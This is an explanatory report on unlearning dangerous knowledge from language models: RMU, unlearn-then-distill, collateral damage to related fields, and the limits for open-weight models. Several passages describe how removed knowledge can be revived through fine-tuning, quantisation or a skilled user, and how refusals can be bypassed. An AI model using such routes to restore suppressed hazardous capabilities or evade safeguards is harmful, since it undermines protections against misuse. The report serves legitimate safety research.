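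People can also restore the knowledge without meaning to. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) found that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions that contained none of the forgotten material brought some of it back. The paper's addition to RMU reduced this recovery in a 3-billion-parameter model, but the paper does not claim to prevent it. According to research cited in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026), forgotten knowledge can even be revived by quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Many people quantise open-weight models to run them on cheaper computers.

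### Training a fresh copy

The most promising results come from combining unlearning with distillation. A developer first suppresses the knowledge in one model, the teacher, and then trains a fresh model, the student, to imitate the teacher's outputs. For example, if the teacher still has some Korean in its weights but never produces any, the student is unlikely to learn it, because it learns only from those outputs.

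Lee and colleagues found that such students relearned the removed skill much more slowly than their teachers. In some tests, the students were nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

Starting from a blank student is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the teacher's weights and repairing them by distillation:

damaged weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random noise

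This α is unrelated to the one in RMU. When α is 0.6, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20 before noise is added. β controls the amount of noise. More damage made the removed skill harder to relearn but took more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the tamper resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% as much computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires classifying every document.

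This is still very expensive. If retraining a model would cost $100 million, unlearning and then distilling it would cost $60 million to $80 million. The cost is easier to justify for a company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one, as many do, because it only has to add an unlearning step first.

These figures come from small models and simple skills. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter model, the method again slowed relearning, but general knowledge fell by about 5%, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they used too little text for the repair, 0.015% as much as in the model's original training. A large developer could test this, but nobody seems to have published such a test on a leading model.

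It may be better to plan for removal before training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method, similar to Anthropic's GRAM, that steers biology text into a designated set of weights the developer can later delete. Biology text the labellers missed also went mostly into those weights. When the labels contained errors, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did. But it doesn't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

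### Damage to related knowledge

RMU lowered Yi-34B's virology score to below chance, though the virology questions came from an ordinary academic exam. A medical student would find the resulting model nearly useless for revising virology. The model's general knowledge score fell by only two points because virology is a small part of the general exam.

Removing knowledge of one subject can damage knowledge of a related one even when neither concerns weapons. Li and colleagues used RMU to make Zephyr-7B forget international and professional law. Its score in jurisprudence, which they had wanted to preserve, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics did much less harm to econometrics, where the score fell from 45.6% to 41.2%.

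Ataee and Triantafillou measure this damage by comparing the forget set, harmless text from the same field, and general text. For each kind of text, they estimate how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight and how much unlearning changes these sensitivities. Their "adjacency gap", which should be large for a precise method, is the change on the forget set minus the change on the same-field text.

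Applying RMU to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed the pattern by 7.05% on the forget set, 6.04% on the related text and 0.24% on general text. The gap of about one percentage point between the first two is smaller than the margin of error on the related text, so RMU barely distinguished dangerous material from harmless related text. The model's perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose roughly 100-fold on the related text but did not rise on general text, so a developer who checked only general text would have missed the damage.

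Unlearning can also make a model answer harmless questions badly when they contain particular words. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes research in which terms from the forget set had this effect. A farmer who asked about vaccinating cattle against anthrax might get nonsense because the question included the word "anthrax".

Making the removal more durable can do more damage to a model's general knowledge. *SAUL* (2026) compared several methods on Zephyr-7B, each tuned so that the model scored close to chance on WMDP. Zephyr scored 58% on general knowledge before unlearning. Three of the methods kept that score at about 54%, but one designed to resist relearning reduced it to 41%.

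### Dangerous skills from harmless parts

Barez and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would apply even if a developer could erase facts cleanly. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which draws on many pieces of knowledge and the skill to combine them. If a developer removed every known attack on a computer system from a model, the model might still reconstruct one from ordinary programming concepts. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove those concepts too, which would make the model useless to most of its customers.

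Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with a weapon. That inference was reasonable for the models of early 2024, which mostly repeated information from their training data. It is less reliable for a model that can work out a missing step, because WMDP measures knowledge of facts and doesn't test whether the model can manage without them.

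Barez and colleagues don't report an experiment in which a model rebuilt a skill after losing the relevant facts, so it's unclear how often this would happen. They also suggest that removing knowledge could make a model less safe. A model without information about a type of software flaw can't warn a programmer about it, and might write it into new code.

Li and colleagues partly accept that removing dangerous knowledge can also remove useful knowledge. They didn't use RMU on chemistry because they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. They also warn that removing knowledge of computer security may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They are more confident about removing subjects such as the history of biological weapons programmes, which a model can probably lose without becoming much worse at medicine.

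### Hosted and open-weight models

Suppression may be enough for a hosted model, because users can't access the weights. Someone who gets past the model's refusals will still get poor answers on the suppressed topic. Fable 5 had no such second barrier behind its safeguards. Users can still paste in the missing facts, but the company can monitor the conversation.

Customers who fine-tune a hosted model could restore the removed knowledge. Li and colleagues point out that the company hosting the model can repeat the unlearning after the customer's training and before putting the model into service. It would have to do this for every customised model and check each for damage. Approved users, such as virologists, could use the original model instead.

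With open weights, the developer can't run the unlearning again on copies people have already downloaded. Unlearning still stops people who download the model and only ask it questions, which helps if most people who would misuse it have little skill. But, as with filtering, one competent person can restore the knowledge for everyone else, and nobody can recall the copies. A company would face the same problems if someone stole the weights of its hosted model.

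As of early December 2026, no major developer appears to have said publicly that it relied on unlearning to keep dangerous knowledge out of a released model. Maiwald and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma as released models trained on filtered data. The developers of two open biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, also left viral data out of training instead of removing the knowledge later. Companies publish so little about their safeguards that one could have used unlearning without saying so, particularly before distilling a smaller model.
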